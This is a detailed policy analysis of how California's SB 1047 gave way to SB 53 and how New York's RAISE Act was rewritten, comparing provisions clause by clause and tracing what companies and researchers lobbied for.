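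The best defence of SB 53 is that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light. If the law wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer has to publish some documents. Under SB 1047, the same mistake could have exposed the developer to audits and lawsuits. This argument is sensible, but it does not address Newsom's fear that the public would feel safer than it was.

The burden on companies is a better explanation for the veto than size, which probably wasn't decisive, since Newsom later signed a bill with the same supposed defect. This explanation fits his remark at Dreamforce, the cuts that followed negotiations with his administration, and Wiener's explanation that a liability bill "didn't fly". The growing evidence of risk might have made Newsom more willing to accept an imperfect threshold, but that would not explain why the duties became so much lighter.

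### Clause by clause

The table compares the final texts of the two bills by how each provision would affect a company like Alder, the invented developer with a large model and $3 billion in revenue, which both bills would cover. "Kept" means the provision has about the same force in both, and "weakened" means it requires less, protects fewer people or carries a smaller penalty.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
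|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Written before training; must meet a standard of reasonable care | Published description of the company's approach to ten topics; no set standard | Weakened |
| Following the framework | Required | Required | Kept |
| Reviewing the framework | Yearly; changes published within 30 days | The same, with reasons for changes | Kept |
| Cybersecurity | Must have reasonable protections | Must describe its practices | Weakened |
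| Shutdown capability | Required | None | Dropped |
| Risk assessment before release | Required, with test records that others could replicate | Must publish summaries of the assessments its own framework calls for | Weakened |
| Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Required | None | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | None | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
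| Signed compliance statement | Every year, from a senior executive | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Weakened |
| Checks on computing cluster customers | Required | None | Dropped |
| Ban on misleading safety statements | Only where they broke another state law | Stands alone; exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for critical risks | Weakened |
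| Attorney general's access to the full framework | On request | No such right | Dropped |
| Fines | Up to 10 or 30 percent of training compute cost | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Damages and court orders sought by the attorney general | Available | None | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Nine members | None | Dropped |
| Updating the thresholds | By regulation | By recommendation to the legislature | Weakened |
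| CalCompute | State must plan it, if funded | State must plan it, if funded | Kept |
| Public report with each new model | None | Required | New |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | None | Sent to the state in confidence | New |
| Incident reports from the public | None | State must accept them | New |
| Compliance through an equivalent federal rule | None | Allowed for incident reporting | New |
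| Ban on local frontier AI safety rules | None | Yes | New |

Of SB 1047's twenty provisions in the table, SB 53 kept four, weakened seven and dropped nine. It also added five new ones. These totals depend on how the bills are divided, and they give the yearly review of a document the same weight as the ban on releasing a dangerous model. But most ways of counting would still show that SB 53 dropped nearly everything that would have let the state judge or restrict a model, while retaining much of what helps outsiders learn about models, often in weaker form. In the preamble to SB 53, the legislature still says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law doesn't require them to take it.

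SB 53 weakened the fines in some ways but made them easier to incur. The percentage fines in SB 1047 applied only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, Alder could owe up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document. The business groups called this excessive for what might be a paperwork error, though $1 million is about three hours' revenue for Alder.

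### The whistleblower clause in full

Both bills prohibit a developer from silencing or punishing certain people who report dangers. They differ on who those people are and what they can report, and the protection is narrower in the later bill.

SB 1047 would have protected employees in general. Its definition of "employee" also included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers involved in "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm". SB 53 protects only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Nearly the same wording that extended protection to outsiders in SB 1047 now excludes most employees.

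SB 53 also set a harder test for what an employee can report. SB 1047 would have required reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The employee therefore has to point to a danger that is both particular and very large.

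In other ways, SB 53 better protects the employees it covers. SB 1047's ban on retaliation named only reports to the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles workplace complaints. SB 53 adds reports to federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate. It also lets courts award legal fees to an employee who wins. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

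Suppose that three people at Alder come to believe that its new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus:

- A tester on the safety team tells the attorney general. Both bills protect her. If she tells only her manager, SB 53 still does.
- A sales engineer notices the same thing while preparing a demonstration and tells the attorney general. SB 1047 would have protected him. SB 53's special protections don't, because assessing such risks is not his job. If he reports that Alder is ignoring its own safety framework, he can still use California's general whistleblower law, because ignoring the framework is now illegal.
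- A freelance tester, whom Alder hired to look for exactly this kind of problem, tells the attorney general. SB 1047 would have protected her, and SB 53 does not.

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, investigated these changes in December 2025 and argued that the law had created only an illusion of protection. Its main point is right, since far fewer people qualify. But the article goes too far in saying that, unless an employee predicts a catastrophe, the law protects a report only after someone has been hurt. A covered employee can also report any violation of the act, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The article seems to have mistaken the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve injury or death, for a list of what employees may report. In the whistleblower chapter, that list only helps define which employees are covered.

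The article also says that Newsom's experts recommended protecting contractors. But Bommasani and colleagues left that choice to lawmakers, writing that broader coverage "may provide stronger accountability benefits but also imposes greater cost".

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI told the Public Press that companies had worried about trade secrets and whistleblowers who might misuse the protections. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to say who had taken part. The reporters asked for legislative records, but the Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

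### Could SB 53 have passed without SB 1047?

Two parts of SB 53 clearly come from SB 1047. The first is CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Both bills set up a 14-member group to plan the cluster, preferably at the University of California, and describe its purpose in nearly the same words. SB 53 moved the deadline for the plan from January 2026 to January 2027. The idea cannot have come from Newsom's experts, because SB 53 included it before they published their final report, and they treated public funding for AI research as outside their scope. Both bills order a plan for the cluster rather than its construction, and only if the legislature provides the money.

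California also kept whistleblower protection. Bommasani and colleagues recommended it too, but Wiener had put it in SB 53 before they published even a draft. The bill reuses a phrase from SB 1047, which shows that someone was working from the older text.

The origin of the disclosure rules is less clear. The Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 drew on SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the expert report. In the law's preamble, the legislature says that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. Given these other sources, California might well have required frameworks even without SB 1047.

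Several kinds of evidence would support that view:

- Records from the governor's office before September 2024 that show a plan for an expert report on frontier models, or a willingness to sign a disclosure law. Newsom had ordered state agencies to study AI risks in 2023, but that work concerned threats to California's infrastructure and did not set rules for developers.
- A California proposal for mandatory safety frameworks that predates SB 1047, or a promise from the bill's later opponents, made before it appeared, to accept such a rule.
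- A similar law in a state whose drafters had not worked from either California bill. New York and Illinois can't serve as examples, since New York's bill borrowed from SB 1047 and the Illinois law follows SB 53 closely.

There is some evidence that SB 53 may have looked moderate partly because legislators and companies remembered the stricter SB 1047. Anthropic, which KQED reported was the first large AI company to support SB 53, told the Assembly committee in a letter that it had considered the "lessons learned" from SB 1047. It contrasted the new bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". However, Anthropic wanted SB 53 signed, so it had a strong reason to suggest that the governor was right to veto SB 1047.

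The veto of SB 1047 helps explain the timing of California's disclosure law. Newsom commissioned a report when he vetoed the bill, and Wiener added the disclosure rules three weeks after the final version was published. Without SB 1047, California might have passed a disclosure law eventually, but probably not in September 2025.

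## What New York passed and what its governor signed

The RAISE Act became law, but it lost most of what made it stricter than California's SB 53. The legislature made the first cuts in June 2025, a month before SB 53 contained any rules on safety frameworks, so SB 53 can't explain them. In December, Governor Hochul obtained a complete rewrite modeled on SB 53, which can explain what the act lost at that stage.

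### The first draft and the June cuts

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Senator Gounardes introduced it on 27 March, drew heavily on SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Like SB 1047, it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. It set penalties at up to 5 percent of a developer's computing costs for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones, half of SB 1047's rates. Its whistleblower section covered contractors and unpaid advisers involved with "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm", the same phrase SB 1047 used.

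That whistleblower section was broader than the one California later enacted. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company's work posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm could have reported it to the attorney general or within the company, even if the company was not breaking a law. An employee who suffered retaliation could have received up to $10,000. The sales engineer and the freelance tester at Alder, whom SB 53's special protections leave out, would both have qualified.

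Plural's *S 6953* (2025) records amendments on 3 and 9 June, days before the vote. The amendments removed the whistleblower section, the yearly outside audit and some less-noticed provisions. One of these would have let courts disregard corporate structures that developers set up to avoid liability. Another would have made a company publish a safety framework before it started training its first frontier model. Without that rule, the company had no duties under the bill until it finished training.

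The amendments also replaced the percentage penalties with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. This raised the maximum for developers that had spent less than $200 million on computing and lowered it for those that had spent more. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the limit on a first penalty fell from $50 million to $10 million.

### Which companies and models the June version covered

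Both chambers passed a text on 12 June, which the New York State Senate printed under the same title. It applied to any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent a total of more than $100 million on computing for such models. The total counted only the final training run, at published cloud prices, so abandoned experiments and private discounts did not affect it. Birch, with its $150 million model and little revenue, would have been a large developer.

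The bill also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can have similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million and the larger model exceeded the bill's thresholds. Supporters had meant this clause for companies like China's DeepSeek, and when Hochul's rewrite omitted it, one of Lapowsky's sources complained that "they just let China off the hook."

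The complaint overstates the clause's effect. A company that had spent $5 million on a distilled model still had to meet the separate test of $100 million in total spending before the bill covered it. At the $6 million reported for DeepSeek-R1, it would have needed about seventeen such models to reach that total. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) makes a similar mistake by listing the $5 million figure among the tests for a large developer. The clause would have mattered more for companies that the bill already covered. If Alder had spent $8 million distilling its largest model into a cheap one, the cheap model would have needed the same testing and safeguards.

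### The ban on unreasonably risky releases

The strictest clause in the June version barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Suppose Alder's tests had shown that its new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and that users could easily get around the safeguards. If the remaining risk was unreasonable, releasing the model would have been illegal. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release, or sought a penalty of up to $10 million afterwards. The ban also covered Alder's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and testing.

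Under the rewritten act, Alder must publish a summary of its risk assessments and follow its own safety framework. If the framework rules out releasing such a model, releasing it breaks the law, and Alder faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework doesn't rule it out, the act allows the release. Alder could even change its framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

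The ban's test was objective, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that it was met. Two commentaries described the ban in opposite ways, neither of which the text supports. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* took it to cover models that "the developer determines" are too dangerous, which would have made it nearly voluntary. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as unreasonable.

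The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, had a point about uncertainty. Unlike SB 1047, New York's bill did not list what courts should consider, so a company could not have known in advance how much risk was too much. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) defended the ban and the bill's requirement of reasonable safeguards because they would have given the public recourse against a company that failed to protect it. SB 53 offers much less recourse, since a company can comply by following its framework even if the framework is poor.

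### Why a governor prefers an amendment to a veto

A chapter amendment lets a governor write a bill's replacement instead of only stopping the bill with a veto, and the sponsors still get a law with their names on it. Bragg and Mellins found in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024) that Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate, and vetoed about one in eight.

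Timing adds to her leverage. By custom, the legislature holds a bill until the governor asks for it, so she can choose to negotiate in December, when lawmakers have gone home and the public is paying little attention. The Senate passed the RAISE Act nearly unanimously, with far more votes than an override needs. But when Bragg and Mellins wrote, legislators had not overridden any of Hochul's vetoes, although Democrats had for three sessions held enough seats to do so. According to Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the bill would have died if Hochul had not acted by the end of the year.

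According to Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"*, the agreement is apparently not legally binding, the talks are private, and the original text is the law until the governor signs the second bill. The group knew of no case in which the legislature had gone back on a deal.

People who work with these deals disagree about whether they are better than a veto. Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal told Bragg and Mellins that an amendment at least moves an issue forward, and that lawmakers can pursue the rest later. But advocates find it hard to revive interest in a dropped clause after news coverage of the new law. After Hochul removed the public database from a bill meant to expose the owners of anonymous companies, Reinvent Albany said it would have preferred a veto, so that the public could see what had happened.

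### Ten days in December

The bargaining took ten days and began when Hochul offered to replace the bill's entire text with SB 53's. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that neither side seemed willing to compromise, and that a veto looked likely if this was her final offer. Both sides had raised money for her. According to The American Prospect, the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the industry group Tech:NYC had held fundraisers for her. Lapowsky reported that one held by Bores had raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions.

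The sponsors won some changes. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a new oversight office and stricter wording on safety frameworks. California requires a framework to describe how a developer "approaches" ten subjects, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A vague document might meet California's rule but not New York's, though a company could easily write one framework that meets both. The deal also allowed higher fines for repeat violations, although Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million.

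The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) and BillTrack50 (2025) confirm the December signing date, and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) confirms the March one. The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March. The rewrite, which postponed the start to 1 January 2027, reached Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it a week later. On a literal reading, New York therefore had a ban on unreasonably risky models, with penalties of up to $30 million, for eight days, which was probably too short for it to have any practical effect.

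### What replaced the June version

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Rewritten, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duties | Developers with over $100 million in total computing costs and a frontier model that cost over $5 million | Developers with over $100 million in total computing costs | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Distilled models | Included at any cost | Included above $5 million | No special rule |
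| Unreasonably risky releases | Ban | Ban | No ban |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate" ones | "Appropriate" ones | Those in the developer's own framework |
| Attorney general's access to the full framework | On request | On request, except where federal law forbids it | No such right |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Maximum penalties, first and later violations | 5 and 15 percent of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
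| Court orders under the act | Available | Available | No provision |
| Oversight office | None | None | New office that can make rules |

The revenue test leaves companies like Birch with few duties and little enforcement. The main penalty clause in the text that the New York State Senate (2026) published names only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine if Birch fails to report an incident. But as computing gets cheaper, a rich company may train a model with more than 10^26 operations for $80 million. The rewrite covers that model, which the June version would have exempted.

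In her approval memo, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of words like "unreasonable" and "appropriate", but her rewrite removed the ban instead of defining an unreasonable risk. Vagueness also doesn't explain the lower fines or the revenue test, since a $30 million fine is as specific as a $3 million one.

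### The oversight office

The office is the largest addition in the rewrite. Neither SB 53 nor the June version had one. It is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which also polices cybersecurity at banks and insurers. The office receives incident reports and companies' summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and it must publish a yearly report starting in 2028. Large frontier developers pay its costs.

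Large developers also have to register with it every two years and name their major owners. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration, which is the only outright ban on operating a model left in the act. The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so a full year's delay would cost Alder about an hour's revenue in fines.

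The office's power to make rules could matter more than its fines. Carnegie Endowment noted that the office can create new transparency requirements by regulation, while California relied on existing agencies. The act gives examples, such as making companies submit their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. It does not clearly let the office set safety standards. When the office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The act does not mention switching models off, so requiring a kill switch would probably need another law.

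The state has started preparing for January. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that registration opened on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Did California's law pull New York's towards it?

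Governor Kathy Hochul's draft rewrite of the bill closely mirrored California's SB 53, as Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) confirmed from a copy. Hochul said the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and created a "unified benchmark", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The rewrite's preamble also lists "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a phrase from the California law, among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers.

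The industry also wanted uniformity. Before the deal, Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC argued that if New York matched California, "we've just created a national standard". After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Andrews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction". But according to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and Hochul's first draft did not reflect those preferences.

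Hochul often amends legislation and the industry strongly opposed this bill, so she would probably have weakened it even without SB 53, and she might have vetoed it. SB 53 gave her a finished text that another Democratic governor had signed and the companies were already preparing to follow. That made it easy to replace the whole bill, when she might otherwise have bargained over the June version clause by clause.

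The sponsors presented the result as a victory over that approach. Bores said they had proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the act the strongest in the country, Route Fifty reported. Gounardes had a good case on incident reporting and oversight, but the New York act lacks the whistleblower protections section that SB 53 has.

### What the earlier versions left behind

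Besides the name and the reporting deadline, the signed act kept mostly small provisions from the June version, such as the rule that it covers models operating even partly in New York. Every version of the RAISE Act also set the maximum penalty for a repeat violation at three times the maximum for a first one, as SB 1047 had, even as the amounts fell.

In May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the rewrite, Gounardes revived the idea behind the ban with a bill that would require the new office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) says the standards are meant to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Regulators would write them after consulting developers and academics, and would review them every year. Defining acceptable practice in advance would answer Hochul's complaint about specificity better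 than her own rewrite did. The bill was still in committee in June. Two months later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* observed that no law in force required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

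## What companies and the public asked lawmakers to change

Comparing drafts shows when a clause changed, and letters to lawmakers can help show who wanted the change. Lawmakers received a great many letters about SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sent the most detailed list of requests. Lawmakers granted roughly half of what it asked for in August 2024, and SB 53 included most of the rest a year later. But SB 53 left out the liability rule that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal.

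### Anthropic's fifteen requests

The bill was stricter in June 2024 than when it reached Newsom (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). It would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to receive companies' safety frameworks, accredit auditors and update the computing thresholds. Developers would have had to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to sell access to them at uniform, published prices.

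On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill if lawmakers made certain changes. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state penalize a company for an inadequate safety framework before any harm occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months writing a framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

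Anthropic proposed that any company spending more than $100 million to train a model be required to publish a framework, but be free to decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the company failed to publish or follow its framework, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If flaws in the framework contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

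Suppose Alder, the invented large developer, publishes a framework with weak tests for biological weapons. Under the July version of the bill, the attorney general could have sought a penalty immediately. Under Anthropic's plan, the state would probably have had to wait until someone used the model in an attack, and a court could then have held Alder partly responsible. The possibility of liability would have given Alder a strong financial reason to improve its tests, but only if it took the risk seriously beforehand.

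The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. Judging by that list and the bill's final text, lawmakers granted four of Anthropic's fifteen requests, partly granted seven and refused four.

Lawmakers removed the penalty of perjury for false compliance statements and the rule on uniform prices. They made the quality of a company's framework a factor in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic had also noticed that a company might have been unable to let outsiders test a model until the model had passed its tests. Lawmakers seem to have fixed this, since the final text exempts "reasonable evaluation" from the rules on using a model.

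The partial concessions are more complicated:

- On enforcement, lawmakers limited fines on developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. This went further than Anthropic had asked, since it would have accepted earlier fines for lying about a framework. But the attorney general could still seek a court order to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred.
- Lawmakers abolished the Frontier Model Division but gave its most important jobs to the Government Operations Agency, including writing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Anthropic had wanted that agency only to raise the threshold. The board overseeing this work grew from five members to nine.
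- Anthropic wanted fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, to create a new covered model only if it cost more than $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Lawmakers adopted the $10 million test alone. A company that spent $20 million fine-tuning a $500 million model could have owed the bill's full duties, while Anthropic's threshold would have been $50 million.
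- Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, but they still had to keep detailed records before release.
- They had to publish a redacted framework, as Anthropic wanted, but also send a copy to the attorney general.
- Contractors could use a developer's internal process for whistleblowers and did not need their own, although Anthropic had wanted to remove them from that section altogether.
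- The bill no longer named deletion of a model as a remedy, but it didn't adopt Anthropic's alternative of locking the model away.

Lawmakers refused to drop the checks on customers of computing clusters, to narrow what whistleblowers could report, or to extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. They also kept a broad definition of critical harm, although Anthropic had wanted them to exclude authorized US military and intelligence operations and remove a catch-all clause covering "other grave harms".

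On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". In the letter, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It still objected to the attorney general's power to seek early court orders and worried that audits might become another form of pre-harm enforcement.

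### Opponents who asked for less, or for no bill

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed SB 1047 because the federal government should regulate frontier models. It requested no changes to the text. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision" (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to having the attorney general and a state board handle weapons risks, but not to anything the bill would have required companies to do. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI opposed the bill's rules on outside evaluations and incident reporting, but the August letter mentions neither.

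Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote in June to complain of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic demands on companies that release open models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that another Meta official said in August that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, according to ThePrint.

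The trade groups mostly wanted to stop the bill. Eight days after the amendments, a business coalition said in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. NetChoice (2024) and its co-signers accepted that supporters had made changes in good faith, but objected that the bill still regulated how companies developed models instead of how people misused them. In September, a coalition said in a letter published by CCIA (2024), a computer and communications trade association, that the changes had touched only "the edges of the bill".

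The Chamber was wrong to compare AI developers to engine makers held "automatically liable" for whatever others built with their engines. Under the amended bill, a developer broke the rules on preventing harm only by failing to take reasonable care, and harm counted only if the developer's model had caused or materially enabled it. The Chamber also argued that a bill based on computing power and cost would leave cheaper dangerous models unchecked. This may have influenced Newsom, who made much the same argument in his veto message five weeks later.

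Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected on 2 August to the bill's perjury penalty, its lack of a cost threshold for fine-tuning, and the risk that competitors could get confidential audit reports through public-records requests. The final text addressed all three objections. The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. This was an exaggeration, because the bill's definition of a developer required a large amount of computing.

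Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which support open-source software, asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", and lawmakers replaced the phrase with the more familiar "reasonable care". The three groups also praised CalCompute, as the digital rights group EFF (2024) had in March, though EFF called the bill's rules for developers "abstract and confusing". This support helps explain why Wiener could treat CalCompute as uncontroversial when he started work on SB 53.

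### Researchers and employees

Supporters mainly asked lawmakers to leave the bill unchanged. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* and warned against removing its basic measures. They particularly endorsed its whistleblower protections. The amendments a week later kept most of the basic measures and made the bill stricter in a few respects. For example, state rules for auditors became binding, and auditors could face penalties for knowingly misrepresenting their findings.

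AI companies' employees also influenced how legislators described the problem. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its June analysis of SB 1047 with an open letter from current and former employees, who said companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The letter asked the companies, not legislators, to be more transparent, but the committee wrote that the bill sought to strengthen the weak obligations the employees had described.

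### What lawmakers granted

The table compares the main requests with the amended SB 1047 and with SB 53. An entry in the last column means that SB 53 matches the request, not that the request caused the match.

| Request | Who made it | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Granted | Granted |
| Remove uniform pricing | Anthropic | Granted | Granted |
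| Clarify "reasonable assurance" | Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | Granted, as "reasonable care" | No such duty |
| Make a framework's quality a factor in liability | Anthropic | Granted | No liability rule |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | Partly granted; another agency took over its main jobs | Granted |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Anthropic | Partly granted | Largely granted |
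| Remove contractors from whistleblower rules | Anthropic | Partly granted | Granted |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | Anthropic | Refused | Granted, except for imminent danger |
| Exclude US military and intelligence work; delete the catch-all harm | Anthropic | Refused | Granted |
| Drop checks on cluster customers | Anthropic, California Chamber of Commerce | Refused | Granted |
| Drop the shutdown requirement | Andreessen Horowitz, California Chamber of Commerce | Refused | Granted |
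| Replace computing thresholds with a test of capability | California Chamber of Commerce | Refused | Refused |
| Leave regulation to the federal government | OpenAI, California Chamber of Commerce | Refused | Refused, though a federal rule can replace state incident reports |
| Keep the basic safety measures | Bengio and colleagues | Mostly granted | Mostly refused |

Wiener said the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times reported. That is good evidence of the company's influence, but it doesn't show that the company prompted every change. By June, five weeks before Anthropic's letter, Wiener had already promised the committee further work on enforcement, whistleblowers, the Board of Frontier Models and moving CalCompute into the state's university system. The committee had also just removed the limited duty exemption, which the International Center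 for Law & Economics (2024) had objected to in a coalition letter. Several critics also disliked the perjury clause.

The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning is probably the best sign of Anthropic's influence, because the company had named the figure three weeks earlier. The threshold also helped academics and open-source developers, because it guaranteed that small modifications of a large model would not make someone a developer under the bill. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, though, called the amendments "more about optics than substance" and said they did little for either group.

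The concessions did little to reduce the opposition. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly speaker that the bill had improved but still had substantial problems. Anthropic blamed the bill's supporters, saying they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". Earlier amendments might not have helped much either, since the trade groups' main objection in their letters was to regulating development at all.

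### Refused in 2024, enacted in 2025

The table's last column supports part of the claim that failure weakened later bills. SB 53 included nearly every change that Anthropic sought but didn't get in 2024. It fines companies for failing to publish required documents, report incidents or follow a framework, and for making false statements about the framework. This is close to the limited enforcement Anthropic proposed in July 2024.

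Anthropic may not have caused all these changes. According to the committee's final analysis, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Anthropic supported the bill by then. The 15-day deadline doesn't prove copying either, because the EU's AI Act uses the same limit for some serious incidents.

SB 53's lack of a liability rule is harder to explain as a victory for Anthropic. In August 2024, the company warned Newsom that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. It wanted something stronger as well, such as liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules, but SB 53 includes none of these.

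Anthropic's own plans had also changed by July 2025, when it published *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal, state or international lawmakers. It would require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and, with each new model, a summary of their tests and safeguards. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would protect employees who reported it. The proposal focused on disclosure and did not repeat the liability rule.

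That proposal appeared within days of Wiener's rewrite of SB 53, so it probably wasn't the source of the main disclosure rules unless his staff had seen it earlier. It may have influenced the revenue threshold for large developers, however. Anthropic gave $100 million a year as an example, and the Assembly committee proposed the same figure later that month.

### Comments on the expert report

Newsom's experts gave some of SB 1047's supporters another chance to influence policy. Bommasani and colleagues list 24 reviewers of their March 2025 draft, most of them academics and none listed as affiliated with an AI company. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both signed the letter supporting SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for scepticism about predictions of AI catastrophe.

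This supports the account that the same people shaped many of the texts, but access did not guarantee influence. Bengio, who reviewed a draft of the report, had urged legislators to keep SB 1047's basic measures, yet the final version recommended disclosure and did not endorse the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

### Who supported the later bills

Companies said less about SB 53 and the RAISE Act than they had about SB 1047. The positions below come mainly from the Future of Life Institute, with some from the companies' letters and the reactions to New York's law described earlier.

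| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then cautiously favoured it | Endorsed | No position listed before passage; supportive after signing |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position on the bill | No position listed before passage; supportive after signing |
| Google | Opposed | A trade group representing it opposed the bill | A group with ties to it opposed the bill |
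| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Opposed through affiliated groups |
| xAI | Its chief executive, Elon Musk, supported it | No public position | No public position |

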